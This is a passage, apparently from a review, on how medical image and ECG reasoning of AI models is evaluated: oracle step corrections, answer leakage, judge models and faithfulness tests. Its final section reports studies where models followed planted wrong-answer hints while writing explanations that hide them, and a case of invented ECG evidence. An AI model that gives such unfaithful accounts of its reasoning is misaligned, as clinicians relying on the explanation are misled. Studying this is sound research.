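1. The model works through a case, and the evaluator keeps its output at every step.
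2. The evaluator swaps the output of one step for the reference answer. The image and the question stay the same.
3. The model continues from the corrected step and gives a new final answer.
4. After doing this for every case, the evaluator compares final accuracy with and without the correction.

The step whose correction raises accuracy most is the bottleneck for that model on those cases. Oh and colleagues' GT-RDA score is an extreme version of this test, since it corrects every step except the final decision. A small gain is harder to interpret than a large one, because the model may already do the step well, or it may do a later step so badly that the correction doesn't improve the final answer.

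### Correcting what the model saw and what it knew

Yang and colleagues applied the method to 11 models, using the 7,031 medical image questions in *ClinHallu*. Each model writes its reasoning in the same three parts as the reference traces: a visual step, a knowledge step (similar to criterion selection), and an integration step (similar to the diagnostic decision).

The image is *x*, and the reference versions of the visual, knowledge and integration steps are *v*, *k* and *r*. A prime marks the model's own version of a step, and *a*′ is the model's answer. *G* is the model, which also receives the question each time.

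| Correction | What the model produces from what it receives |
|---|---|
| Visual step | (*k*′, *r*′, *a*′) = *G*(*x*, *v*) |
| Knowledge step | (*r*′, *a*′) = *G*(*x*, *v*′, *k*) |
| Both | (*r*′, *a*′) = *G*(*x*, *v*, *k*) |

After a visual correction, the model writes a new knowledge step, so part of the gain may come from the better description helping it recall the relevant knowledge. Correcting the knowledge step leaves the model's own description unchanged, including any mistakes.

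The same corrections keep the error rates of the steps apart. For each step,

*H* = cases with an error in that step / all cases

A judge model assesses the tested model's original visual step, the knowledge step the tested model writes after receiving *v*, and the integration step it writes after receiving *v* and *k*. A misread image therefore doesn't count again as a knowledge error. The table gives averages over the four source datasets for five of the models.

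| Model | Final accuracy | Visual errors | Knowledge errors | Integration errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 80.1% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.1% | 41.9% | 18.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.8% | 50.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| MedGemma-4B | 53.2% | 51.1% | 33.4% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.7% | 65.9% | 45.5% | 18.1% |

All 11 models made errors more often in the visual step than in either of the other two, but many of those errors did not lead to a wrong answer. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, Qwen3-VL-32B misdescribed 47.8% of the images but got only 21.4% of the answers wrong, so in at least 26.4% of the cases it answered correctly despite a flawed description. The accuracy gains from correcting one step, averaged over all 11 models, show which errors affected the answers.

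| Dataset | Visual step corrected | Knowledge step corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | +15.5 | +4.6 | +20.0 |
| PathVQA (pathology) | +12.7 | +12.3 | +22.1 |
| MedFrameQA (several images per question) | +13.2 | +15.7 | +24.7 |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | +13.8 | +33.4 | +43.4 |

*Gains in percentage points.*

On MedXpertQA, the models made visual errors in about 61% of cases and knowledge errors in 43%, yet correcting the knowledge step helped more than twice as much as correcting the visual step. A developer who went by error rates alone would have worked on the wrong step, unless the reference knowledge helped by revealing the answers.

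Each gain is also a net figure, the answers fixed minus the answers broken. Correcting the visual step on MedXpertQA fixed 42% of the wrong answers and broke 22% of the right ones. The models started with about 43 right answers in 100, so the correction gained roughly 24 and lost 9. Some of the lost answers may have been right by luck. Others may have changed by chance, because the models generated their reasoning at a setting that makes repeated runs differ. An evaluator could measure the chance changes by giving a model its own visual step back, unchanged, and counting how many answers flip.

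A correction can also fail because the model doesn't finish its reasoning after a step is replaced. Yang and colleagues report that this often happened with MedGemma-4B, which gained 24.7 points on MedXpertQA from correct knowledge but only 8.6 from correct knowledge and vision together. The unfinished reasoning also explains part of the model's high rate of integration errors.

Training can't necessarily remove a bottleneck once it has been found. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on reference traces for two of the datasets. On PathVQA, training on the visual step alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points, about half of the 9.2 points the model gained when it was given the correct visual step. Training on complete traces raised accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 for training on answers alone. On VQA-RAD, training on the traces led to a gain of 3.3 points, only slightly more than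 the 2.4 from answers alone.

Visual errors fell too, from 32.3% to 22.6% on VQA-RAD and from 34.7% to 27.6% on PathVQA. The same generator wrote the training traces and the references, so part of the drop may come from the model learning to describe images the way the generator does. Training on the knowledge step alone raised accuracy on PathVQA by 2.9 points, even though visual errors rose from 34.7% to 44.8%.

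### When one correction needs the other

Testing one correction at a time can mislead. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions under four conditions.

| Correction | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | – |
| Vision | 70% | +20 |
| Knowledge | 55% | +5 |
| Both | 85% | +35 |

The separate gains add up to 25 points, but the joint gain is 35. Correcting knowledge adds 5 points by itself and 15 once vision is correct, so testing only single corrections would understate how much knowledge matters. The figures fit a set in which 50 answers are right from the start, 20 need only better vision, 5 need only better knowledge, 10 need both and 15 stay wrong even after both corrections. The 10 that need both would stay wrong under either single correction, which would explain the larger joint gain.

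Yang and colleagues' question about the teenage athlete's hip injury shows how this can happen. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mistook the torn-off fragment of pelvis for a fracture of the femoral neck, at the top of the thigh bone, and named the wrong muscle. When given the correct list of muscle attachments, it still tried to match a muscle to a femoral neck fracture and gave the same wrong answer. When also given the correct description of the image, it named the right muscle. The published case doesn't include a result for correcting the description alone, which might have been enough.

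A factorial design tests every combination of corrections. For two steps there are four conditions, and the interaction measures how far the joint gain departs from the sum:

interaction = *p*₁₁ − *p*₁₀ − *p*₀₁ + *p*₀₀

Here *p*₀₀ is accuracy with neither step corrected, *p*₁₀ and *p*₀₁ are the accuracies with one step corrected, and *p*₁₁ is accuracy with both corrected. The invented example gives 85 − 70 − 55 + 50 = 10 points. Three steps need eight conditions and *n* steps need 2ⁿ, so the work grows quickly as steps are added.

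If corrections never make a right answer wrong, the interaction equals the share of cases that need both corrections minus the share that either correction alone would fix. The interaction can therefore be zero even when both kinds of case are common, and only the case-by-case results can distinguish them.

Yang and colleagues' average gains imply interactions of −0.1 points on VQA-RAD, −2.9 on PathVQA, −4.2 on MedFrameQA and −3.8 on MedXpertQA. The two corrections therefore overlapped slightly on average. MedGemma-4B's unfinished reasoning accounts for about half of the MedXpertQA figure. The limit of 100% accuracy also lowers the interaction, because a model that is right 95% of the time after one correction can gain at most five points from the other.

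In *What Breaks in Multi-Image Schema Application?*, Xu, Li and Ma (2026) ran a cleaner factorial test on a task outside medicine. The model sees 16 images. One is a table of made-up codes for colours and head shapes, another shows two characters holding different objects, and the other 14 are distractors. The model has to find the two characters by what they hold and combine the codes for their colours and head shapes into two names. The two corrections are a written copy of the code table and a description of the two characters' appearance. They gave 72 of these puzzles to GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 5.

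| Correction | Correct answer | Correct answer in the required format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 42.6% |
| Code table | 46.3% | 36.6% |
| Characters' appearance | 98.1% | 97.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

The models could read the table but often failed to find or describe the characters. Xu and colleagues also tested this directly by asking what the two characters looked like, and the models described both correctly only 49.1% of the time.

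The interaction is 8.8 points when the scoring includes the format requirement, but only 1.4 points when it doesn't. Most of the apparent interaction arose because the written table made two models more likely to omit the required final line. The correction that worked repaired several operations at once, from finding the right character to keeping the two in order, so the experiment doesn't show which of these had failed.

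### True measurements, imperfect ones and no image

An evaluator can supply, distort or withhold a measurement more easily than a visual description, because a measurement is a single number and a description combines many observations. *DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does all three with measurements from abdominal CT scans. The benchmark has 10,000 questions in four groups: whether an organ or lesion is present, what its measurements are, how findings compare, and what they mean medically. Models can call software tools that return organ volumes and densities, either true values from radiologists' outlines or imperfect ones from an automatic segmentation program. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

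| What the model receives | All questions | Measurement | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 38.5% | 29.3% | 27.4% |
| Image and tools with true measurements | 48.5% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| The same, with random errors of about 10% | 38.3% | 39.6% | 45.5% |
| Image and tools, but no measuring tool | 32.3% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| True measurements as text, no image | 54.4% | 63.3% | 59.1% |

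*The rows with random errors and without the measuring tool cover about 850 and 1,150 questions.*

Chen and colleagues conclude that measurement is the main bottleneck. The best evidence for this is the medical reasoning column. The measurement column is much weaker evidence, because a model that is asked for the liver's volume and given that volume only has to copy it. The score of about 64% is surprisingly low for copying, but some questions require a ratio or percentage, and the model may not have found or used every value it needed.

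The model did better with the numbers alone than with the image and the tools. Models without special training in tool use ran out of steps on 17–18% of the questions, so making a model fetch the correct measurements also tests how well it uses tools. Correct measurements were of little use to the smaller Meissa-4B because it couldn't reason with them. It scored 33.0% from the numbers alone and 38.2% from the image alone.

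The success without an image also reflects the design of Chen and colleagues' questions, most of which can be answered by applying a rule to measurements. A spleen of 621 cm³, for example, counts as moderately enlarged because it lies between 500 and 800 cm³. Chen and colleagues warn against extending the result to radiology in general, where the answer may depend on the shape of a tumour's edge or a change since the last scan. Random errors also did less damage to medical reasoning than to measurement because these ranges are wide. The measured volume of that spleen would have to be off by about 20% to change its grade, while the options in a measurement question can be 3% apart.

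Errors in the tools' measurements seemed to reduce accuracy very little. A version of Meissa-4B trained to use the tools scored 63.8% with true measurements and 60.9% with measurements from the segmentation program. Chen and colleagues describe this as keeping 93% of the benefit, using the 25% expected from guessing as the baseline. The figure is 89% if the baseline is instead the 38.2% that the untrained model scored on images alone.

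Even that overstates how well the segmentation program works, because it outlines organs but no tumours or cysts. On the 25 question types that concern only lesions, it supplied no lesion measurements, yet the model's accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 59.0% with true values. Chen and colleagues found that the model had learned to infer the answer from the organ's measurements and general knowledge. On whether the pancreas contains a lesion, the model was more accurate without lesion measurements (66.5%) than with them (37.7%). The 12 question types about whole organs give a better estimate of how much imperfect measurement reduces accuracy, which fell from 70.2% to 63.6% on those questions.

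### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

A model that describes an image before answering may do worse than one that answers at once. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on five sets of medical image questions, with and without written reasoning before the answer. Written reasoning lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 comparisons. Average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 67.0% for Gemini-3-Flash and from 76.4% to 62.1% for Hulu-Med-7B. Written reasoning did help Qwen3-VL on general image questions, but the paper shows those results for no other model.

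Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to perception. Medical findings are often faint, so the model's first description of the image may be vague or wrong. As the text grows, the model relies more on what it has written and less on the image, so the early mistake affects the rest of its reasoning. Consistent with this, accuracy fell faster with written reasoning than without it when the images were blurred, and fell further when the image was removed. Direct answers stayed fairly accurate even for an all-black image, which suggests that they came partly from the wording of the question.

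If poor perception is the cause, better visual information should help written reasoning most. Wu and colleagues gave four models a box around the relevant region, a description by an expert-level model, or both, on the SLAKE dataset.

| Model | Direct, no aid | Reasoning, no aid | Direct, both aids | Reasoning, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.9% | 66.2% | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 74.0% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
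| Lingshu-7B | 82.0% | 75.8% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.4% | 63.2% | 88.5% | 77.9% |

The aids closed the gap for three of the models. Wu and colleagues say the aids reversed it, but leads of 0.1 to 0.2 points are ties. Written reasoning no longer hurt performance, but it didn't improve it.

Hulu-Med-7B's results remain unexplained. Its direct answers hardly improved with better visual information, and its answers with written reasoning still scored more than ten points lower. Wu and colleagues suspect that medically trained models answer partly from language patterns. The instructions may also matter, since the direct prompt required a single word or phrase, while the reasoning prompt required step-by-step reasoning and an answer in a set format. A model trained mostly on short answers could lose points on the reasoning prompt even if it interpreted the image correctly.

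### How early errors spread

Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Failure Cascades*, looked for the same spreading of errors inside the written reasoning. A judge model marked each sentence as valid or invalid, and they calculated two figures for each answer:

first failure point = position of the first invalid sentence / number of sentences

failure accumulation rate = invalid sentences after the first failure / all sentences after it

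Suppose a model writes eight sentences, and the second, third, fifth, sixth and seventh are invalid. The first failure point is 2/8 = 0.25. Four of the six later sentences are invalid, so the accumulation rate is 0.67.

Across four models and three datasets, answers were more often wrong when the first failure came early. Wrong answers also had more invalid sentences after the first failure than correct answers did. This fits a cascade, but a hard image could produce the same pattern without one by making every sentence about it more likely to be wrong. The judge's rule is also partly circular because it counts a sentence as valid if it agrees with the reference reasoning or helps to reach the correct answer. Reasoning that leads to a wrong answer will contain fewer such sentences.

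Jung and colleagues then trained models to avoid early failures. When an answer was wrong, the training penalised each invalid sentence, and the penalty for the first sentence was *e* ≈ 2.7 times that for the last. The share of cases whose first failure occurred in the first 40% of the text fell from 58.6% to 13.4%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no extra penalty for early mistakes, reduced it to 21.6%.

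The new method improved accuracy much less, by 0.4 to 1.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the model. If early errors caused most wrong answers, such a large reduction in them should have raised accuracy more. The same judge model, GPT-5-mini, supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the models may partly have learned to write opening sentences that it accepts. Replacing only the first invalid sentence with a correct one and letting the model continue would directly test whether early errors lead to wrong answers.

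### Does the correction give away the answer?

A corrected step can raise accuracy because it contains the answer. For a recording with a PR interval of 240 ms, an evaluator could correctly supply either "PR interval 240 ms" or "prolonged PR interval". Given the number, the model must still recall the upper limit of normal and compare the interval with it. The phrase gives the result of that comparison, which comes close to stating the diagnosis of first-degree AV block.

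In Yang and colleagues' hip case, the reference description places the bone fragment at the anterior inferior iliac spine, and the reference knowledge lists the rectus femoris as the muscle attached there. A reader with no medical training could match the two phrases and choose the right muscle. Corrections like these make the last step easy, so the low rates of integration errors are weak evidence that models reason well.

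Answers can leak into a prompt unnoticed. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents extracted values from technical datasheets. The people preparing the questions had added descriptions, and a late code review found that most of them contained the number the agent was supposed to find. The developers rewrote the descriptions and restricted the prompt to a fixed list of fields. They also note that they had chosen the questions and scoring limits before the repair, and that rerunning the test does not undo those choices.

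One safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the question write the description. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this rule in *Perception or Reasoning?* with four models on 17 sets of image questions. To test perception, a stronger model described the image, and the tested model answered with the help of that description. To test reasoning, the tested model wrote the description, and the stronger model answered from it.

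Such a description might omit information needed to answer the question. *Perception or Reasoning?* checked this by having the tested models answer from their own descriptions alone, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. When counting recovered errors, the paper treats an error as a perception problem if any of four attempts succeeds, but its reasoning test allows only two attempts. On a four-option question, random guessing would succeed at least once in 68% of cases with four attempts and in 44% with two. The paper may therefore overstate the role of perception.

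An evaluator can also test a finished description for leaks by giving it to a reader that lacks the image and the relevant knowledge. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for short hints that accompany image questions. Small text-only programs picked an answer from the options alone, then from the options and the hint. The hint never improved their choices significantly, so it probably didn't contain the answer in a form such simple programs could detect. A capable medical model is unsuitable for this test because it might do the remaining steps itself and reach the answer from a description that doesn't leak it.

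Accuracy alone can fail to reveal that a medical image gives away the answer. In a case from *MedQA-MM* (2026), the label "Left fallopian tube" largely named the answer, and the tested model cited the label in its reasoning but still chose the wrong option. Removing the label also removed legitimate evidence, the arrows that showed where to look.

When the supplied text is a long reasoning trace, the evaluator can check where the answer first appears. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) drops every result for which the supplied part of the trace already contains the answer and recalculates the score. Doing the same for oracle replacement would show how much of the gain remains when the correction doesn't state the answer.

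Changing a single detail in the reference description tests whether the model uses the correction at all. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) gives a procedure for editing a medical model's reasoning so that a reader relying only on the text would answer differently, for example by changing "left" to "right". An evaluator could edit a reference description in the same way without changing the image. If the answer changes with the text, the model is following the description even where the image contradicts it.

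## Checking the reasoning a model writes in its own words

In a scripted test, the evaluator decides which question comes next. When a doctor asks a model about an ECG, the model instead writes a paragraph in which it selects its own criteria, describes the evidence and draws a conclusion. An evaluator can grade this paragraph, called the reasoning trace, without imposing a sequence of questions. But free text has no reference answers, so the evaluator has to identify the claims in the trace, then check each one against the recording and medical knowledge.

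### Running code on the recording

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram et al., 2026) presents ECG_ReasonEval, a system that does this automatically. It checks perception (whether the findings in the reasoning trace are present in the signal) separately from deduction (whether those findings point to the right disease). Deduction roughly combines criterion selection and the diagnostic decision.

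Suppose a trace says that the time between heartbeats is irregular and concludes that the patient has atrial fibrillation. The perception check works as follows:

1. A segmentation model marks the waves in each lead and computes values such as the average PR interval.
2. An AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5, splits the trace into separate findings, here "irregular intervals between beats".
3. The agent writes a short program for each finding, runs it on the recording and corrects the code if it crashes.
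4. The program returns true or false for each finding.

To validate the checker, Xu and colleagues gave it cardiologists' reports instead of model traces. They drew 1,000 reports with their recordings, used a tenth to tune the system and tested it on the rest. It verified 83% of the findings overall, and every finding in 67% of the reports. When they reversed the descriptions, for example by changing "elevation" to "depression", the checker still verified every finding in 12% of the reports.

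The 12% of reversed reports accepted in full should be compared with the 67% of true ones, since both figures count whole reports. Reversal cut full acceptance by about four fifths. The checker may not have detected the reversal in every report it rejected, because it also rejected a third of the true ones.

Physicians who reviewed the failures in the tuning set traced 63% to small segmentation errors near a limit, such as a QRS complex measured at 121 ms instead of 120. In 17% they agreed unanimously that the cardiologist's report was wrong. One such report mentions a short PR interval that looked normal to the reviewers. The tuning set had only about 100 reports, so if a third of them failed, 17% is about six reports. That is too few to estimate how often cardiologists err, but enough to show that their reports are not a perfect reference.

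The result also depends on the agent. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku as the agent, the checker verified only 51% of the cardiologists' findings. Two evaluators who use different agents can't compare their scores.

### Looking up the disease

The deduction check never touches the recording. Xu and colleagues collected articles on each diagnosis from four websites, including Wikipedia and the ECG library LITFL, and had language models extract the diagnostic criteria. The system deletes the diagnosis from a trace and converts the remaining text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the *k* entries with the most similar embeddings and calculates

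precision at *k* = retrieved entries for the correct disease / *k*

If the recording shows left bundle branch block and three of the five retrieved entries describe that condition, the score is 0.6.

To test this, three physicians wrote their own criteria for each diagnosis. The entry closest to a physician's criteria was for the right disease 79% to 83% of the time, depending on the physician. Xu and colleagues note that the system worked with very different writing styles. One physician described incomplete right bundle branch block only as a pattern that doesn't meet the criteria for the complete form, and the system still retrieved many of the right entries. But that description names the complete form, so the system may have matched the name without using any criteria.

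"Correct disease" means the true label of the recording, so the deduction score measures whether the trace describes that disease, even if the findings it cites are not in the recording. This makes "deduction" a misleading name. A model that wrongly sees irregular intervals in a regular recording and concludes that the patient has atrial fibrillation scores zero, although its inference is sound, while a model that invents findings typical of the patient's actual disease can score 1.

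### What the models wrote

Xu and colleagues gave four tasks to two models trained on ECG signals, OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, and to two general-purpose models. One task was to choose among eight hospital diagnoses, and the other three were to pick the diagnosis, the rhythm or the waveform abnormality from longer lists. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four tasks.

| | Findings verified | Traces fully verified | Deduction (precision at 5) | Final accuracy |
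|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 0.07–0.21 | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 0.08–0.19 | 8–14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, raw numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 0.09–0.22 | 14–18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plotted ECG | 52–59% | 3–6% | 0.20–0.25 | 20–22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plotted ECG | 63–67% | 15–16% | 0.27–0.48 | 28–39% |
| Physicians | 83% | 67% | 0.75–0.78 | – |

*The physicians' row comes from the validation tests, in which they did not perform the four tasks.*

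Part of the large gap between Gemini's 15% to 16% and the cardiologists' 67% probably comes from length, since a longer trace, like a longer scripted chain, has more chances to fail. At Gemini's rate of about 65% per finding, a trace with four independent findings would pass 18% of the time, close to the actual figure. At the cardiologists' rate of 83% per finding, a report with four findings would pass 47% of the time (0.83⁴), so a figure nearer 47% than 67% is probably a fairer comparison.

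OpenTSLM's best result supports this explanation. On waveform abnormalities, the checker verified 60% of OpenTSLM's findings and 64% of Gemini's, but it fully verified 30% of OpenTSLM's traces and only 16% of Gemini's, probably because OpenTSLM's traces were shorter.

Even the share of findings verified has no baseline. "Regular rhythm" is true of many recordings, so a model could often get it right without using the ECG. Checking each reasoning trace against several other patients' recordings would show how many of its findings are true of almost anyone, much as swapping the ECG did in the scripted test.

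### What the correlations support

Xu and colleagues found that final accuracy correlated strongly with deduction (*r* = 0.70) and hardly at all with perception (*r* = 0.18). They conclude that models can classify well without perceiving the signal correctly, but the correlations fall far short of showing this.

Each point in the calculation is one model's average on one task, so the correlation can't show whether the model misread the recordings it diagnosed correctly. To find that out, an evaluator would have to compare accuracy between traces that passed the perception check and those that failed it.

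The correlations also rest on very few points. The published results reproduce the 0.70 for deduction and 0.18 for perception only when Gemini is excluded, which leaves 16 points. Including Gemini's four results raises the correlations to about 0.88 and 0.50. Even if the 16 points were independent, a correlation of 0.18 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.35 to 0.62, and they aren't independent, because each model supplies four of them.

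The deduction score correlates highly with final accuracy partly because both compare the model's output with the same label. A model that names the right disease will usually have described it too.

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better perception, and the best evidence for this is Claude's results. Claude was more accurate with plotted ECGs than with raw numbers on all four tasks, but on three of them the checker verified a smaller share of its findings from the plots.

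In one published example, Claude correctly diagnoses a heart attack but cites deep Q waves that the recording doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues suspect the model settled on the diagnosis first and then invented the evidence, partly because the text begins with the diagnosis. They may be right, but a model that misread the recording in a way that happened to support the correct diagnosis could have written the same text.

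### A judge that never sees the image

Checking claims with code requires a signal that a program can measure. A simpler method is to have a language model compare the written reasoning with a reference text, but the judges that Oh and colleagues criticise in earlier ECG work are not given the recording. If the model being checked writes that a PR interval of 240 ms exceeds the limit and indicates first-degree AV block, the judge will rate the reasoning as sound, even if the interval in the recording is 160 ms.

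Good agreement with human graders doesn't remove this problem, because agreement can differ between criteria. A judge might reliably assess whether a conclusion follows but not whether a finding is present. Jung and colleagues compared their judge with one medical student on 355 reasoning steps and found 84.8% agreement (kappa 0.71). But *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, cites a study of real cases in which more than 400 physicians' ratings differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. In another study it cites, the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating a judge separately for each criterion.

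In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), medical experts write out the reasoning for each question as a list of steps, and the judge decides whether the model's text supports each one. This catches omissions but can miss a false statement added to an otherwise complete account, because no expert step corresponds to it.

For chest X-rays, a radiologist's report can stand in for the image. Fan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ChestX-Reasoner*, have GPT-4o list the observations in a model's trace and match them with the report. GPT-4o has also extracted from the report the observations needed to answer the question, which serve as the reference reasoning. The evaluation gives three scores:

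factuality = model's observations that agree with the report / all of the model's observations

completeness = reference observations that the model mentions / all reference observations

effectiveness = model's observations that belong to the reference reasoning / all of the model's observations

The overall score is the average of factuality, completeness and effectiveness. In an invented example, the reference reasoning consists of an enlarged heart and congested vessels, and the report also rules out a collapsed lung. A model lists an enlarged heart, no collapsed lung, fluid on the left and normal ribs. The report doesn't mention ribs, but Fan and colleagues count unreported normal observations as correct because radiologists often leave them out. Factuality is therefore 3/4, completeness 1/2 and effectiveness 1/4, for an overall score of 0.5.

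The rule about normal observations lets a model raise its factuality by listing healthy structures, but doing so lowers its effectiveness. Fan and colleagues also assume that radiologists don't miss abnormal findings, but the radiologists in Manning and colleagues' experiment missed 41% of the nodules. A model therefore loses points for correctly reporting a nodule the radiologist overlooked.

Fan and colleagues' own model, also called ChestX-Reasoner, scored 0.531, compared with 0.472 for GPT-4o and 0.349 for the model they started from. Its factuality was between 0.59 and 0.78 on the five tasks, but its completeness was only between 0.24 and 0.52, so it left out much more than it got wrong.

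The comparison favours ChestX-Reasoner, because its training rewarded it for the same factuality score. But that reward explains little of the lead, since the overall score was 0.512 without it and 0.525 with it in the experiment that compared training methods. Training on reasoning extracted from reports seems to have mattered more, since a version trained by reinforcement learning on answers alone scored 0.343, no better than the starting model. The extracted reasoning may have taught the model to detect more in the images or to write more like a radiologist's report, and we can't tell which from the score.

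CheXagent, an older chest X-ray model, diagnosed about as accurately as ChestX-Reasoner but had a reasoning score near zero. An evaluator can grade only the reasoning a model writes down, and an answer without an explanation contains no observations to match. The low score therefore doesn't show that CheXagent detected nothing in the images.

### One prescribed chain or many

Xu and colleagues reject step-by-step scoring for medicine because it assumes one correct derivation. They argue that this assumption suits mathematics, but that different experts often cite different, equally valid findings for the same diagnosis. Clinicians may also stop at one decisive finding, which would count as a failure on a scripted test.

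Oh and colleagues accept the point about stopping early. They describe their scores as measures of structured verification, to be read alongside ordinary accuracy. Their test is also less rigid than the objection implies, since its logic diagrams allow several routes to a diagnosis. Cases from one of the two data sources cover 73 routes to 17 diagnoses. Within a single case, though, the model has to follow the route the evaluator chose.

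Under Oh and colleagues' soft completion score, a model isn't penalized for giving a diagnosis when it should have asked for further findings; the evaluator corrects the decision and continues. Gemini-3-Flash completes 11.3% of the PTB-XL chains on that score, compared with 6.8% on the strict one. Early decisions therefore account for some failures, but most chains still fail at other steps. A model that can't find a notched wave when asked where it is would have the same trouble with any line of reasoning that depends on the notch.

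One advantage of the prescribed chain over free text is that the model can't choose easy claims. A free-text trace that mentions only a regular rhythm and normal P waves could pass Xu and colleagues' perception check even if it omits the finding that decides the case. In one of their examples, OpenTSLM correctly reports inverted T waves but doesn't connect them with the tall QRS complexes, though the two together could indicate a thickened left ventricle.

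Oh and colleagues plan to weight findings by certainty and clinical severity, so that a model can stop early when it has enough evidence. One way to set the certainty weights would be a likelihood ratio, which says how much more common a finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it:

odds after the finding = odds before × likelihood ratio

If half of the patients have the disease, the odds are 1 to 1. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability to 95% (20/21), and one with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to only 67% (2/3). A test could accept a diagnosis after the first finding and require more evidence after the second.

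A test that lets a model stop early would sometimes still need to require a check for a more serious condition, even when the model is certain of its diagnosis. For example, it would need to require a check for dropped beats, because a model that stops when it finds a long PR interval will miss the dropped beats of Mobitz II.

### Did the stated reasoning produce the answer?

A trace can pass all of these checks even if it played no part in producing the answer. For example, a model could diagnose left bundle branch block from a global impression of the ECG and then write a correct account of the QRS complex. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. They can't determine that process from the text alone, so they change something and observe how the answer and the trace respond.

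One way to check a model's written reasoning is to plant a hint and see whether the explanation mentions it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 multiple-choice medical questions, adding a line that named a wrong option as the correct answer. ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations, and the other two almost never did. A doctor reading those explanations would have found medical arguments for an answer that, in most cases, came from the hint.

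Other models acknowledge hints more often. *Lie to Me* (2026) counted 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models, and the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also varied with the automatic grader used. For OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, one grader found acknowledgements in 81% of cases and another in 72%.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text omits most of what happens inside a model. When they let models generate more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings. But lack of space can't explain the differences between models in Afolabi and colleagues' experiment, because Claude mentioned the hint most often and was the only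 model whose output they had to limit in length.

A model can mention a misleading hint and still follow it. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour of a polygon in 50 scenes that it had answered correctly without hints. When marks in the image pointed to a wrong colour, the model chose that colour in 44 scenes, 40 of them without mentioning the marks. When a misleading sentence accompanied the marks, it answered wrongly in 49 scenes but mentioned neither hint in only 6. An evaluator who counted only the errors where the model mentioned no hint would have concluded that it had improved.

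Planted hints test whether a trace conceals an outside influence. Researchers edit the trace to test whether the answer depends on it. *Position, Not Provenance* changed one clinical detail at a time in the reasoning of two medical vision-language models on questions about radiology images. It then gave the edited text back to the model, either as the model's own unfinished reasoning or as outside evidence. The table shows how often the answer changed to the one that the edited text implied.

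| | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Edit placed in the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Only edits to whether a finding is present | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Only edits that swap left and right | 17.2% | 47.4% |
| Same edits presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |

*The second and third rows are subsets of the first. The left–right rates rest on 29 and 38 questions.*

Rewording the reasoning without changing its medical content altered the answer in only 3.3% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 0.5% for MedGemma, so the models were responding to the content of the edits. This is good evidence that the text can drive the answer, but weaker evidence that the models reason in steps, because LLaVA-Med's traces average about 11 words. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the entire trace says that it appears enlarged, changing "enlarged" to "normal" is close to changing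 the answer itself. But both models often kept their answer when a left–right edit made their stated reasoning contradict it, and mistaking one side for the other can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

Editing a detail in the question tests whether the model's reasoning trace changes with the evidence. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this with text-only medical questions and 14 models, most of them small or from before 2026. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still discussed the acute form and recommended the same drug. Among the models whose traces they could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the trace's account of the edited detail.

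Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer is not by itself a sign of a fault. The problem is that the models' traces ignored the new detail. A careful reader might reach the same answer, but would notice that the question now concerned a different condition.

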